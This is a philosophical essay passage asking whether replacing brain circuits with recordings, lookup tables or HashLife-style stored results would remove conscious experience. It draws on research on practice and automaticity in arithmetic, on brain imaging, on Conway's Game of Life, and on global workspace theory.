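In the 2022 scenario, a functionalist can say that the replay removes experience because it stops neurons from affecting one another. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe a case where a functionalist can't give that answer. They simulated a network of five neurons with two input nodes. A green light switches on both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light switches on only one node and makes one neuron fire. They use the network to stand in for whichever computation a functionalist believes is conscious, and don't claim that five simulated neurons can see green.

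Gidon and colleagues recorded the network's response to green and then attached a simulated voltage clamp to each neuron. Each clamp continuously compared its neuron's voltage with the recording and injected current only if the two differed. When they presented a red light, the clamps supplied the missing input, and all five neurons fired as they had for green. When the light was green, the voltages already matched, so the clamps injected nothing and the neurons drove one another as they would have without the clamps.

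With the clamps on, however, the network goes through the same sequence whatever the colour of the light, so its computation has changed by the functionalist's own standards. If the original computation produced an experience, switching on an amplifier that injects no current could alter or remove that experience.

Gidon and colleagues contrast the clamp with "green glasses" that turn every colour green before it reaches the network. The glasses produce the same firing but don't affect the computation, because the network would still respond differently to a different signal. The broken link to the frame store in Bishop's robot works the same way.

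It is debatable whether the idle clamp leaves cause and effect unchanged. Gidon and colleagues say it does, because they think of causes as physical mechanisms, and the current through the synapses still makes the neurons fire. On another view, neuron A causes neuron B to fire only if B would not have fired without A. With the clamp on, B would have fired anyway, so a functionalist who takes this view can say A is no longer the cause.

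Simple versions of that view have trouble with backup causes. In an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which the 2025 paper also discusses, Jones has decided to commit an immoral act, and a device in his brain will make him do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't, so the device stays inactive. Jones's own decision seems to have caused the act, even though the device would have made him commit it anyway.

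Functionalists can also accept the result. Gidon and colleagues argue that the clamps become part of the system and change its functional organisation. They also note that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to everything a system could do, implies that an idle clamp can reduce consciousness. This position is consistent, but it requires believing that a device can change what someone is experiencing without changing anything that happens in their brain except what the device is measuring.

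### From recordings to tables

These thought experiments change different features of a circuit, so an objection to one may not apply to another. The table below compares them in a case where the usual inputs arrive, with causes understood as physical mechanisms, as in Gidon and colleagues.

| What the surgeon leaves in place | Would it have responded correctly to other inputs? | Do the circuit's neurons fire as usual? | Do they make one another fire? |
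|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The circuit with idle clamps | No | Yes | Yes |
| The circuit with a forced replay | No | Yes | No |
| A recording instead of the circuit | No | No | No |
| A lookup table instead of the circuit | Yes | No | No |

Chalmers's reply to Bishop gives no reason to think that a lookup table removes experience. The stripped robot loses its beliefs because it would respond wrongly to other inputs, whereas the table would respond correctly to all of them. If someone with a table in their visual cortex looked at a green apple instead of a red one, they would say it was green. A sceptic might still claim that the table destroys beliefs formed inside the replaced circuit, but they would have to argue that the table's processing is too simple, which is what Block thought of his conversation machine.

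However, the table responds only to changes in its inputs. A single table for the three-neuron circuit described earlier has no neuron B to silence, so at the level of neurons it preserves the circuit's organisation no better than a recording does.

Objections based on missing causal steps therefore apply to tables as well as recordings. If the participant stops seeing green because her neurons no longer make one another fire, then a table that replaces some of those neurons should also remove whatever experience depended on their interactions. The table keeps one causal link that a recording lacks, since the incoming signals determine which row the device reads. Maudlin might count that in the table's favour, because the troughs have no effect on how Olympia's arm moves. But the table still replaces all the steps inside the circuit with a single step from input to output.

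If the participant goes on seeing green throughout the replay, that doesn't necessarily show that the table would preserve her experience. Her neurons still fire in the replay, even when they are scattered, whereas the neurons that the table replaced do not. Someone who thinks that firing alone produces experience could accept that she still sees green during the replay and also hold that the table removes some experience.

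Just before the person adds 23 and 45, an engineer could erase the table's other 9,999 rows. If the device goes straight to the row it needs, it will do the same thing it would have done with the full table. (A device that searched from the top would compare the input with every earlier row, so those rows would take part.) Anyone who agrees with Bishop and Maudlin that idle parts can't affect experience has to say that the person's experience of this sum is the same with one row as with 10,000. So they can't argue that the table preserves the experience because it would have given the right answer to a different sum. They could still argue, as Zuboff does about the visual cortex, that only the signals reaching the rest of the brain matter, but then a recording that sent the same signals on that occasion would do just as well.

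## How does solving a new problem differ from recalling a known answer?

People who do the same sums often enough stop working them out and start remembering the answers. A child who meets 3 + 5 for the first time may count up from 3 on her fingers. A few years later she says "8" straight away and, if asked how she got it, says she just knew. She reaches the same answer by a different route, which seems to feel different. On LessWrong, private_messaging appealed to practised skills for this reason.

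Practice is probably the closest everyday equivalent to replacing a computing circuit with a store of answers, although the store is the person's own memory. With practice, performance becomes fast and takes little effort. Psychologists call this automaticity. They have measured closely how it develops, but know much less about what it feels like.

### A race between memory and calculation

Psychologists used to explain automaticity mainly by saying that a practised task needs less of a limited supply of attention. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argues that beginners are slow because they lack knowledge. They start with a general method, such as counting, and each problem they solve leaves a separate trace in memory. When the same problem comes up again, paying attention to it is enough to start retrieving those traces. Retrieval and the general method then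 run at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Logan calls performance automatic if the answer comes from memory in a single step, regardless of how much practice that took.

As traces accumulate, retrieval finishes first more often, even though neither calculating nor retrieving a single trace gets faster. Suppose that counting out a sum always takes two seconds, and that each trace independently has a 10 per cent chance of coming to mind sooner than that. The chance that at least one trace arrives in time is then 10 per cent with one trace, about 65 per cent with ten (1 − 0.9^10) and about 96 per cent with thirty. Logan simulated races in which the times for both processes varied between attempts. Averaged over all his settings, the general method finished first in only 21 per cent of races after 16 presentations of a problem and 16 per cent after 32.

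The theory also predicts how response times should fall. Each new trace adds another chance of a very quick retrieval, but the quicker the best one already is, the harder it is to beat. The gains should therefore be large at first and then shrink, following a power function:

RT = a + bN^(−c)

RT is the response time, and N is the number of times the person has practised the problem. The constant a is the fastest time they could reach, b is the most time that practice can save, and c determines how quickly they improve. Logan also predicted that the standard deviation of response times would fall with practice, with the same exponent, c. No other theory of skill made that prediction.

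### Counting through the alphabet

Adults already know their sums, so Logan gave them a kind of arithmetic they had to learn from scratch. They checked equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C comes two letters after A. To check E + 5 = K, a beginner goes through F, G, H, I and J, sees that J is not K, and answers "false". People typically say they count this way, and their response times are consistent with it, since each extra letter adds 400 to 500 milliseconds, on top of about a second for everything else.

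Each participant practised 80 equations that used ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5, and saw each equation 72 times over twelve sessions. For true equations in which the number was 2, Logan's fitted curve has a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 milliseconds and c = 0.317. This gives response times of about 2.4 seconds for the first presentation, 1.4 seconds for the tenth and 0.9 seconds for the seventy-second, so most of the speedup came in the first ten presentations. By the last session, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2.

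In a thirteenth session, the participants switched to letters from the other half of the alphabet. They slowed down a lot, and each extra letter again took them about 400 milliseconds. If practice had made them better at counting through the alphabet in general, some of the improvement should have carried over. They had probably stopped counting through the practised letters, rather than learned to count through them faster, because even very fast counting takes longer for five steps than for two.

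Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe a related experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg, in which people answered questions such as "D + 3 = ?" Those who had practised only a few different problems were also quick when they answered them in reverse. Someone who remembers that D, 3 and G belong together can start from either end, while someone still counting would have to go backwards through the alphabet, which most people find awkward.

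Equations with the number 5 fit Logan's curve less well. Response times began to fall faster after about 24 presentations, and several participants said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. Logan had done the same when he tried the task. He remembered E + 5 = J as the psychologist E. J. Gibson, and G + 5 = L as Gordon Logan.

### One method at a time

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agrees with Logan that practice replaces calculation with memory, but denies that the two run in parallel until one produces an answer. On his theory, both may start to become active when a person sees a problem, but the person can complete only one. This could affect experience. If Logan is right, someone who remembers an answer may also have been partway through working it out, and aware of doing so, whereas if Rickard is right, they would have barely started.

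Rickard invented an operation, written #, to compare the theories. To solve 4 # 17, a person subtracts 4 from 17 to get 13, adds 1 to get 14, and then adds 14 to 17 to get 31. Eighteen students who eventually switched from calculating to remembering the answers each practised twelve problems, some with a different number missing, for 90 rounds over five sessions. After a third of the problems, they pressed a key to report how they had just found the answer. One key meant the method Rickard had taught them, another meant memory, and a third meant something else.

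By about the sixtieth round, the students nearly always reported remembering the answer. Each of the eighteen students had twelve problems, and in 90 of these 216 cases, the student calculated the answer up to a certain point and remembered it every time after that. In most of the other cases, the student went back and forth for only a short period. Few students ever reported doing anything other than calculating or remembering.

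The combined response times did not follow a single power function. Rickard separated the attempts by method, using the students' reports and, for attempts he had not asked about, a statistical estimate. Within each method, the times did follow a power function, apart from some deviation while students were switching methods. The students knew nothing about these curves, so the result is good evidence that they could tell whether they had calculated or remembered. They also reported their method moments after using it, so they had little time to forget.

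### When people say they just knew

The reports may be less reliable for ordinary sums, which adults have been doing for decades. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the idea that adults solve sums like 3 + 2 by counting so quickly and automatically that it looks like recall. They were answering a review by Chen and Campbell, who saw no reason to abandon the older view that adults recall the answers to these sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet object that Chen and Campbell reached some of their conclusions by leaving out problems they needed to consider.

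*Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* summarises the dispute over whether people learn to recall the answers to additions or just count faster, and finds no consensus. In one set of results, adults' response times rose by a constant amount each time the numbers to be added went up by one, as counting would produce. Another analysis found that ten-year-olds' response times fitted a change from slow to fast counting better than a change from counting to memory.

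If adults do count, many who say they just know 3 + 2 are wrong about how they got the answer, because they run through the numbers in between without realising it. That would be a real, though very small, case of healthy people overlooking steps in their own thinking. The steps might involve no experience, or experience that passes too quickly for anyone to describe.

Researchers who study children often use speed to decide whether a child remembered an answer. In *Effect of Finger Gnosis on Young Chinese Children's Addition Skills*, an experimenter watched each child do 30 additions and noted whether they counted aloud, moved their lips or used their fingers. Without any of these signs, the experimenter asked how the child had worked out the answer, and recorded it as remembered if the child "just knew" it and had responded fairly quickly. This is a sensible way to classify answers, but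 it guarantees that remembered answers are fast, so their speed can't confirm what the children said. Rickard's result is more informative because his students could press the key for remembering no matter how long they had taken.

### Effort

Remembering an answer usually feels easier than calculating it. Most of the experimental evidence about this is indirect, because it comes from asking people to do two tasks at once. If the second task disrupts the first less after practice, psychologists usually infer that the first now takes less effort.

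*The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* applies this method to addition. The central executive is the part of working memory that directs attention and keeps track of changing information. To solve 9 + 4 by counting, a person has to keep the 9 in mind, move up through 10, 11, 12 and 13, and remember how many steps they have taken. In the experiments, counting made particularly heavy demands on the central executive, but remembering an answer used it too.

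Logan doubts that these experiments measure effort in general. Calculating and remembering are different processes, so a second task can interfere with one and not the other. Experimenters tend to pick a second task that interferes with the beginner's method, so it would be expected to interfere less once people stop using that method. A different second task might disrupt memory and interfere more after practice. Practised people can also use either method, so they can switch to whichever one the second task doesn't disrupt.

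Interference between tasks shows how much they compete for the same mental processes, so a sum may interfere less with other tasks without feeling easier. Logan explains the feeling of ease by proposing that people switch to memory only once remembering has become quick and easy.

### Brain activity before and after training

From 2003 onwards, several research groups trained adults on difficult multiplications and then compared their brain activity on practised and new problems. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. In one of the first of these studies, thirteen people practised 18 problems before their scans. New problems produced more activity in the left intraparietal sulcus, an area involved in handling quantities, and in the left inferior frontal gyrus, probably because they placed a greater load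 on working memory. Practised problems produced more activity in the left angular gyrus, another part of the parietal lobe. Researchers usually interpreted this as a switch from calculating to retrieving facts, and thought the retrieval took place in the angular gyrus.

Bloechle, Huber and colleagues point out in *Fact Learning in Complex Arithmetic* that these studies had scanned people only after the training. If practised and new problems produce different activity then, it is still unclear what the training changed. They therefore scanned 32 volunteers before and after five days of training. The volunteers practised 34 problems such as 36 × 8, typing the answer to each one six times a day. In the scanner, they chose between the right answer and one that was too high or too low by 10. Before the training, they were about equally fast on the problems they would practise and on the others.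 Afterwards, they were 732 milliseconds faster on the practised ones.

After training, the angular gyrus was again more active for practised problems than for new ones, but its activity on the practised problems had not changed since a scan a week earlier. Activity did change in the hippocampus and neighbouring areas, which have a well-established role in long-term memory. Bloechle and colleagues suggest that the angular gyrus helps direct attention to information retrieved from memory but does not retrieve it. They also note that in most of these studies the angular gyrus was less active during arithmetic than at rest, so "more active" for practised problems generally meant a smaller drop from its resting level.

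Bloechle and colleagues can't completely rule out that their volunteers recognised the right answer on the screen without recalling it. But they think recognition was unlikely to be the main strategy, because the volunteers had to produce every answer themselves during training.

Results from children are less consistent. *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children* reports that activity fell for complex multiplications the children had practised, but did not move from one area to another. In *Training causes activation increase in temporo-parietal and parietal regions in children*, which studied children with mathematical disabilities, parietal activity rose for practised complex problems compared with unpractised ones after two weeks of training. The two findings need not conflict, because children at different stages of learning may use different methods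 even after the same amount of training.

Earlier research had also suggested that children rely less on frontal areas and more on parietal areas for arithmetic as they grow up. A 2026 study, *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, looked for this change across the lifespan and did not find it. The study compared people of different ages, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a week's practice changes how adults solve particular problems.

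The adult scans support the view that people who have practised a problem solve it differently, relying more on memory. They provide little evidence about how much the person experiences, because lower activity in the frontal lobe could equally mean that there is less experience or that there is less to do.

### What practised people remember

Practice also affects what people remember of their own actions. Logan mentions a distracted driver who moves off from the lights, changes gear and reaches cruising speed, and then can't remember doing any of it. Beilock and Carr found that skilled golfers remember less of a practised putt than beginners do.

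Logan reviews two earlier experiments on how practice affects memory. Kolers had people read text in which the letters were transformed, for instance by writing words backwards. They remembered these passages better than passages in normal print, which they could read automatically. As they became more skilled at reading the transformed text, they remembered less of it. Fisk and Schneider asked people to pick out words that belonged to a given category, and tested their memory either early in practice or after the task had become automatic. The practised group remembered much less, and showed almost no memory of some words. Fisk and Schneider concluded that automatic processing leaves no trace in memory. But their practised group was also doing a difficult search for digits, while the other group had only one task. Logan thinks the extra task may have been responsible, since other experiments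 show that dividing attention impairs memory.

On his own theory, the ten-thousandth gear change leaves a trace just as the tenth did, but it is much harder to pick out among so many others. Having thousands of traces helps the driver change gear again, because any of them can be used, but it makes it harder to remember changing gear at the last set of lights, which requires one particular trace. Similarly, people are quicker to confirm that a common word is a word than a rare one, but they are worse at recognising whether they saw the common word on an earlier occasion.

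One of Logan's experiments suggests that people store these traces even when the traces do little to speed up their responses. Participants saw strings of letters up to 16 times. Some always decided whether the string was a word. Others alternated between that question and whether they could pronounce it. Repetition sped up responses less for those who alternated, at least among those who began by deciding whether the strings were words. But when Logan asked how often each string had appeared, those who had alternated were just as accurate as those who had not.

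### Less experience, different experience or forgotten experience

Three things could explain why practised people report so little of what they do. They may experience less while doing it, experience something different, or experience much the same as a beginner but remember it less well. The table applies these explanations to a practised sum and a practised action.

| Explanation | Checking E + 5 = J | Changing gear |
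|---|---|---|
| Less experience | J turns up with little or no experience of finding it | The driver has little or no experience of moving the lever |
| Different experience | J comes to mind with a feeling of certainty, or with the name E. J. Gibson | The driver is absorbed in a conversation and has only a general sense of driving |
| Forgotten experience | F, G, H and I still go through the person's mind, but they don't remember this | The driver feels the lever and the clutch, and then forgets |

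For the letter sum, the evidence is strongly against the idea that people count and then forget doing so. If they still went through the letters one by one, adding 5 would take longer than adding 2, but after twelve sessions it took hardly any longer. Only moments after giving an answer, Rickard's students said they had remembered it. People who have practised a problem thoroughly report no counting because they no longer count. The small additions that Thevenot and Barrouillet discuss are an exception if adults really do count them out very quickly, since they might then forget having counted.

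It is much harder to tell whether remembering an answer involves less experience than working it out, or just a different experience. Rickard's students could use the three keys to report which method they had used, but not what it was like. A student who pressed the key for remembering may have had a vivid sense of the answer coming to mind, or may have noticed nothing between seeing the problem and pressing the key. Logan's mnemonics show that remembering can involve thoughts that counting does not, since someone counting from E to J would have no reason to think of E. J. Gibson. But he used those names while he was still learning, and such thoughts may disappear once the answer comes easily.

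A person who once needed 2.4 seconds to do a sum and now needs 0.9 has less experience of the sum, in the sense that it is over sooner. But they are still conscious for the second and a half they saved, so their experience as a whole hasn't shrunk. A loss of effort is just as ambiguous. The feeling of effort is itself an experience, so losing it removes some experience, but a person who no longer has to struggle with a sum may notice more of what is around them.

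Logan offers a reason why people find it hard to observe their own automatic thinking. Calculation often takes several steps, and a person can attend to each one, whereas retrieval takes a single step and may end too quickly for them to observe how it works. This explains why people have little to say about retrieval, but it leaves open whether there is very little experience to describe or a brief experience that they fail to notice.

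All three explanations are still possible for the gear change. A practised adder skips the counting, but a practised driver still makes the same hand and foot movements, so there is still something to feel. Under Logan's theory, the driver could have an ordinary experience that leaves a trace they can't pick out later. But in this theory the quality of a trace also depends on how much attention the person was paying, and a driver deep in conversation may have paid very little. The poor memory could then be due to reduced experience at the time, crowding among the traces, or both. Asking the driver during a gear change would avoid the problem of forgetting, but it would also draw their attention to the lever.

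## Does that difference show that a table would remove experience?

Someone learning a skill feels themselves think about it a great deal, private_messaging wrote on LessWrong, but after enough practice, "internally, you no longer feel how you do it". The comment doesn't spell out an argument about lookup tables, but it suggests this one:

1. A person can reach the same answer with or without the experience of working it out.
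2. The difference comes from whether their brain computes the answer or retrieves it.
3. A lookup table only retrieves.
4. So if a table replaces a circuit that computes, the person loses the experience of working out the answer.

Unlike most arguments about replaced brains, this one starts from something nearly everyone has been through.

### What practised people can report

The commenter gave another example of the same output with different experience. They pictured a spinning Rubik's cube, some friends and a cat, then typed a sentence saying so. They could instead have memorised the whole paragraph and typed it at a set time without picturing anything.

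The words on the screen would be the same either way, but if someone asked afterwards whether the typist had pictured a cat, the honest answers would differ. Similarly, Rickard's students could report whether they had calculated or remembered the answer to a sum. In *becoming black boxish*, a writer who drilled tasks such as typing, mental rotation and rhythm games reports processing less and less detail as the skills improved, and says, "I can feel it, from the inside." When typing, the writer imagines the sound of the words, and what they call a mystery function turns the words into finger movements.

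The writer can describe this change only because it has affected the parts of the brain that produce descriptions. Practice changes both what a circuit does and the signals the rest of the brain receives, whereas a lookup table changes only what happens inside the circuit. The table below compares three people who add 27 and 45.

| Person | What produces the 72 | What they say about it |
|---|---|---|
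| A beginner | Neurons add each column and carry a one | "I carried a one" |
| A practised adder | Neurons recall the answer | "I just knew it" |
| A beginner with a lookup table | A device reads one row | "I carried a one" |

If the patient's experience were like that of a practised adder, we would expect them to say they just knew the answer. Instead, they say what a beginner says, because the rest of their brain receives the same signals as a beginner's. A sceptic can still claim that the patient has lost the experience of carrying, but the change that comes with practice doesn't favour this claim. It fits both the sceptic's view that experience depends on the processing inside the circuit and Zuboff's view that, at least in areas like the visual cortex, only the effects on the rest of the brain matter.

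Oddly, the practice argument also implies that the same table could remove the experience of computing an answer from a child who still counts, but not from an adult who already recalls the answer and so has no such experience to lose.

### Computing without noticing

People also compute many things without seeming to experience the computation. The essay *Consciousness vs. efficiency* argues that we can be fully conscious of only one thing at a time, although the brain does many things at once. Before a mathematician has a sudden idea, the brain has been trying several approaches in parallel, and the mathematician becomes aware of one that looks promising. The essayist says that they are fully aware of their own words only once the words appear on the screen. Saying the words silently first would make the essayist aware of them sooner, but it would be slower.

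If most of the brain's computing is like this, a table could replace many computing circuits without removing any experience. However, the essay relies on introspection, which might miss an experience that leaves no record the person can use. It also uses "conscious" loosely, even describing a compiler, a program that translates other programs, as "conscious" of a process that it carries out in full. The adults in Thevenot and Barrouillet's research would be a better-studied example, if they really do count out 3 + 2.

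Even a device that computes every answer may not go through the steps that the person reports. *HashLife and Permutation City* (2016), a blog post by an artificial intelligence researcher, discusses hypothetically replacing larger and larger parts of a brain with algorithms that produce the right outputs but lose more and more of the brain's structure. A digital adder would run one such algorithm. It works in binary, where 23 is 10111 and 45 is 101101, and it carries a one six times to get 1000100, which is 68. The person would still report that they hadn't needed to carry, because the device would have to send the same signals as the decimal circuit it replaced.

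The binary adder stores no answers, but like the table, it skips the person's own steps. Someone who thinks the table removes the experience of adding column by column should therefore worry that the adder removes it too. Their objection is then to losing those particular steps, so it matters little whether the replacement computes the answer or looks it up.

### Remembering is something neurons do

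When someone practised at addition remembers that 23 and 45 make 68, the digits set off activity in many neurons, and this activity leads to the answer, whereas a lookup table returns one stored entry. Practice doesn't replace neurons with a table, so it shows at most what happens when one neural process takes over from another.

Human memory can also handle situations that are new to a person. The researcher who wrote about replacing the brain with algorithms noted in a follow-up post that some of the brain's circuitry looks like associative memory, which finds the stored item closest to a request. With a little more work, such a memory can combine several stored items to handle a case between them. A full lookup table never needs to find the closest match, because it has an entry for every possible input.

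Human remembering and table lookup are therefore both "retrieval" only in a loose sense. Remembering may involve less experience than calculating, and a table may involve less still. But calculating and remembering are both kinds of brain activity, so the difference between them gives little guidance about what happens when a table replaces that activity.

### Where the carry goes

The experience a table could remove depends on which neurons it replaces. Suppose it replaces only the neurons that add the units in 23 and 45. The carry of 0 still reaches the neurons that add the tens and any neurons that form the thought "I didn't need to carry the one." If those neurons support the person's experience of the carry, the table leaves that experience intact.

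Now suppose the boundary surrounds both columns, and only the answer leaves. The table doesn't compute a carry, but the original circuit didn't send out any signal about the carry either. Even before the replacement, a person asked whether they had carried would have had to look at the digits again and work it out. If an experience of the carry existed only inside this circuit, the person could never mention it, remember it or think about it with the rest of their brain.

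Such an experience could exist, but the practice argument gives no reason to believe that it does. The argument starts from the experience of working something out. People can describe that experience, so signals about it must leave the adding circuit.

The surgeon could also draw a much wider boundary, around the adding circuit and all the neurons that form thoughts about the sum and put them into words. The only signals leaving it would be those that move the mouth and throat. The table would make the person say "68, and I didn't need to carry the one" without any neurons forming that thought. It is much easier to believe that this table removes experience, but it has also replaced a good deal of the person's thinking. The argument for a loss would then resemble Block's argument against his conversation machine and would not depend on practice.

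Some circuits might send out the signal about the carry only on request. *Consciousness vs. efficiency* describes a similar arrangement in software. A fast program checks only whether some code contains errors, and a slower one then rechecks the faulty parts to identify the errors. To a user, the slower program seems to have checked everything at the speed of the faster one. The essay compares this to vision. Only the centre of what we see is sharp, but we tend to think all of it is, because anything we look at becomes sharp.

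A table could imitate a circuit that worked this way. It would need one extra input line. To get the carry, another part of the brain would switch on that line while sending the two numbers again. The extra line would double the table from 10,000 rows to 20,000, half listing answers and half listing carries. The person would find the carry whenever they looked for it and might assume they had been aware of it throughout. Ordinary brains may work like this too. If so, some of what people call the experience of working out a sum arises only when they ask themselves how they did it, and the table would not remove that part.

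### An emulation that only claims to have mental images

The commenter also described a case in which the person's reports stay the same. Engineers optimise a whole-brain emulation so thoroughly that it can no longer picture anything, then add a hack that makes it behave as though it could. When someone asks it to imagine an object, it might use computer-aided design software without experiencing seeing an image.

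The commenter admits that the hack is necessary. Some ways of connecting the design software to the emulation would let the emulation see the images. Without the hack, it could tell us whether it saw them, just as practised people can tell us that they no longer count. A lookup table needs no separate hack because it already sends the signals that lead to the usual reports.

If the hack alters only the emulation's speech, the emulation may know that it has lost its mental images and be unable to say so. Chalmers's reply to Searle rules out this result for a lookup table in the visual areas. The emulation is comparable to a patient with a table only if the hack also makes it believe that it has mental images. In that case, the commenter's example assumes the unnoticed loss that the practice argument was supposed to establish.

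The example also weakens the contrast between computing and retrieving. To decide whether two drawings show the same object, the design software might compute a rotation in small steps instead of looking up the answer, just as some people feel themselves mentally turning an object. The commenter still thinks the emulation might not experience an image, although they acknowledge that someone could say the software itself visualises. If the emulation doesn't experience one, computing the steps isn't enough for the experience, and how the computing connects to everything else must also matter.

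### How HashLife skips steps

The lookup tables described so far have mostly been too large to build. A program called HashLife avoids this problem by storing only the results it has already needed. It runs Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

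A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, so no influence can travel faster than one cell per step. A 4 × 4 block of cells therefore determines its central 2 × 2 block one step later, whatever surrounds it. *Get a Life* explains how to go further with an 8 × 8 block.

1. Take the nine overlapping 4 × 4 blocks that start at every second row and column. Work out the centre of each one step later, and join the nine centres to form a 6 × 6 block.
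2. Take the four overlapping 4 × 4 blocks within that 6 × 6 block. Work out their centres another step later, and join them to form a 4 × 4 block.

The result is the centre of the original block two steps later. HashLife stores this result and, if the same 8 × 8 arrangement turns up again anywhere on the grid, copies it instead of recomputing it. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes HashLife as memoization, which means keeping a function's results for reuse.

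For example, suppose the only live cells in an 8 × 8 block are three in a horizontal row near the middle. One step later the live cells form a vertical line, and a step after that they form the horizontal row again. The first time HashLife processes this block, it computes the vertical line. After that, it goes straight from one horizontal row to the next without computing the vertical line.

Every time the sides of the block double, so does the number of steps that the program can skip.

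| Block | Part whose future the program stores | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 × 2 | 1 step |
| 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 | 2 steps |
| 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 | 4 steps |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 512 × 512 | 256 steps |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 1,024 steps |

There are 2^64 possible 8 × 8 blocks, or about 18 billion billion, but the program stores only those it encounters. Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, writes that in this method "configurations do not actually evolve". A user can find out what will be at a particular place and time without the program simulating every earlier step.

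### Running an emulation from stored results

An emulation could save work in the same way if, for a short time, the activity in a patch of simulated brain depended only on the patch and its immediate surroundings. *HashLife and Permutation City* calls such emulations HashEms and predicts that economic pressure for efficiency will favour them. No one is in exactly the same situation twice, so during ordinary life most of the savings would come from small patches. If engineers ran the same day twice, with the same starting state and inputs, the program could reuse its results for much larger patches.

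Suppose they run the emulation of a child through the morning when she learns to tie her shoes, storing results along the way, and then run the same morning again. If one step represents a millisecond, an entry of the largest size in the table above covers about a second, which is longer than Logan's participants needed to check a well-practised letter sum. The second run could therefore skip a complete piece of thinking, even though the child says and does exactly what she did before.

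In the follow-up post, the researcher compares stored results to ordinary learning. People learning to walk, tie their shoes or read a clock have to concentrate on the details at first, but later they do these things unconsciously, "having essentially hashed them out to operate at a higher level". The researcher concludes that losing consciousness of details is part of authentic human experience, and asks how far up the process could go. On this view, a HashEm loses some experience, but only in the way that everyone does when they learn.

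The comparison doesn't fit the child's second morning, because learning changes the person who learns, while HashLife changes only how the computer arrives at the child's states. Someone who has learned to tie their shoes finds it easy, says so, and can do it while talking. The emulated child finds it just as hard the second time, or at least she says that the loops keep coming undone. She doesn't remember the first run, because its results are stored by the program that runs her and not in her own memory.

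A surgeon could give an adult a device that worked on the same principle. The first time the person added 23 and 45, the device would add the columns and store all the signals it sent. The next time, it would look up those signals and send them again. If the experience of working out a sum depends on computing at that moment, the person would have it the first time but not the second. Yet they would describe both occasions the same way. Someone with an ordinary brain who had learned the answer would instead say they remembered it.

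Others have argued that stored results make no difference to experience. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, which credits the HashLife example to Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, argues that beings simulated in the Game of Life could not feel the program skipping steps, because the rules of their world would stay the same. They couldn't notice it, since noticing would change what happened on the grid. But the essay then infers that their experience can't change either, which already assumes that experience can't change unnoticed.

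The essayist then questions their own example. If skipping two steps is harmless, skipping a thousand seems harmless too. A program that could predict a simulated world's final state might then jump there from the start, skipping the simulated people's entire lives. The essayist found this so strange that they began to doubt the idea of simulating conscious beings. They came to prefer the view that every world that mathematics can describe already exists, so running a simulation doesn't affect the experiences of anyone in it. This view removes the problem, but it is much stranger than either side's view of the lookup table.

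One reader of the essay replied that HashLife had never seemed to them like a genuine simulation of Life, "because it skips steps". They suggested that a program simulates an event if we can get information about the event out of it. By that standard, jumping to the final state doesn't simulate the lives in between. A reader of the 2016 post thought that much of what we call consciousness would take place in the computations that fill the table. If so, the child would have most of the experience on her first morning and less on her second.

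The stored results may also have had no further experience to remove. *time panpsychism and substrate independence* denies that people in two simulations are conscious twice over, and a reply to it finds no strong reason to think that they are conscious even once. If a full second run adds no experience, skipping some of its steps can't remove any. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that identical brains have separate experiences. If someone accepts his argument for emulations, they will think that the child has a second experience when the computer repeats all the steps, and must then decide how many steps it can skip without removing some of that experience.

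None of these arguments settles what happens in the second run, but the case shows that experience could be lost without any change at the boundary. *HashLife and Permutation City* describes a city of emulations whose everyday interactions the program gradually absorbs into the table, until the program reproduces only the signals that leave the city. If two emulated friends would have quarrelled and made up without affecting anything outside, the program can leave out the quarrel. The outgoing signals stay the same, but nobody feels the anger or relief that the friends presumably would have felt if the program had run them in full.

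An event inside the boundary can therefore matter to experience even if no information about it gets out, as long as the part inside can have experiences of its own. Two complete emulated people presumably can, if emulations are conscious at all. A few neurons that add digits almost certainly can't, and it is harder to say whether something as large as the hemisphere in Zuboff's example can.

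## What do theories of consciousness predict about the replacement?

Scientific theories of consciousness disagree about whether events inside the replaced part of a brain circuit matter to experience. Suppose a surgeon replaces a patch of a person's visual cortex with a transition table. The patch handled colour in a small part of the visual field, and a red apple is now in that part. The neurons in the patch used to excite and inhibit one another, and they exchanged signals with other visual areas. The table keeps up the exchange with those areas, but its internal state is only an arbitrary label. The person says that the apple looks bright red. The predictions below are inferences from the mechanism that each theory proposes.

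### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory began with the psychologist Bernard Baars, who suggested that the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work largely independently. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) restate the theory in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their account, the processors work without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when the brain selects that information and sends it to all the processors at once, so that any of them can use it. One of the processors produces speech, which is why people can report what they are conscious of. The information is broadcast by neurons with long fibres, which are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex.

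On this account, the visual table removes none of the experience. The patch belongs to a specialised processor, whose inner workings were never conscious. The table's output still reaches the workspace, which broadcasts the apple's colour as before.

When a stimulus is strong enough to become conscious, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads after about a quarter of a second. This is called ignition. Activity also rises in the circuits that first extracted the information, which here would include the patch. The table has no neurons whose activity could rise, but it sends out the same stronger signals that the neurons would have sent. Dehaene and colleagues define being conscious of something as its entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", and by that definition those signals are enough.

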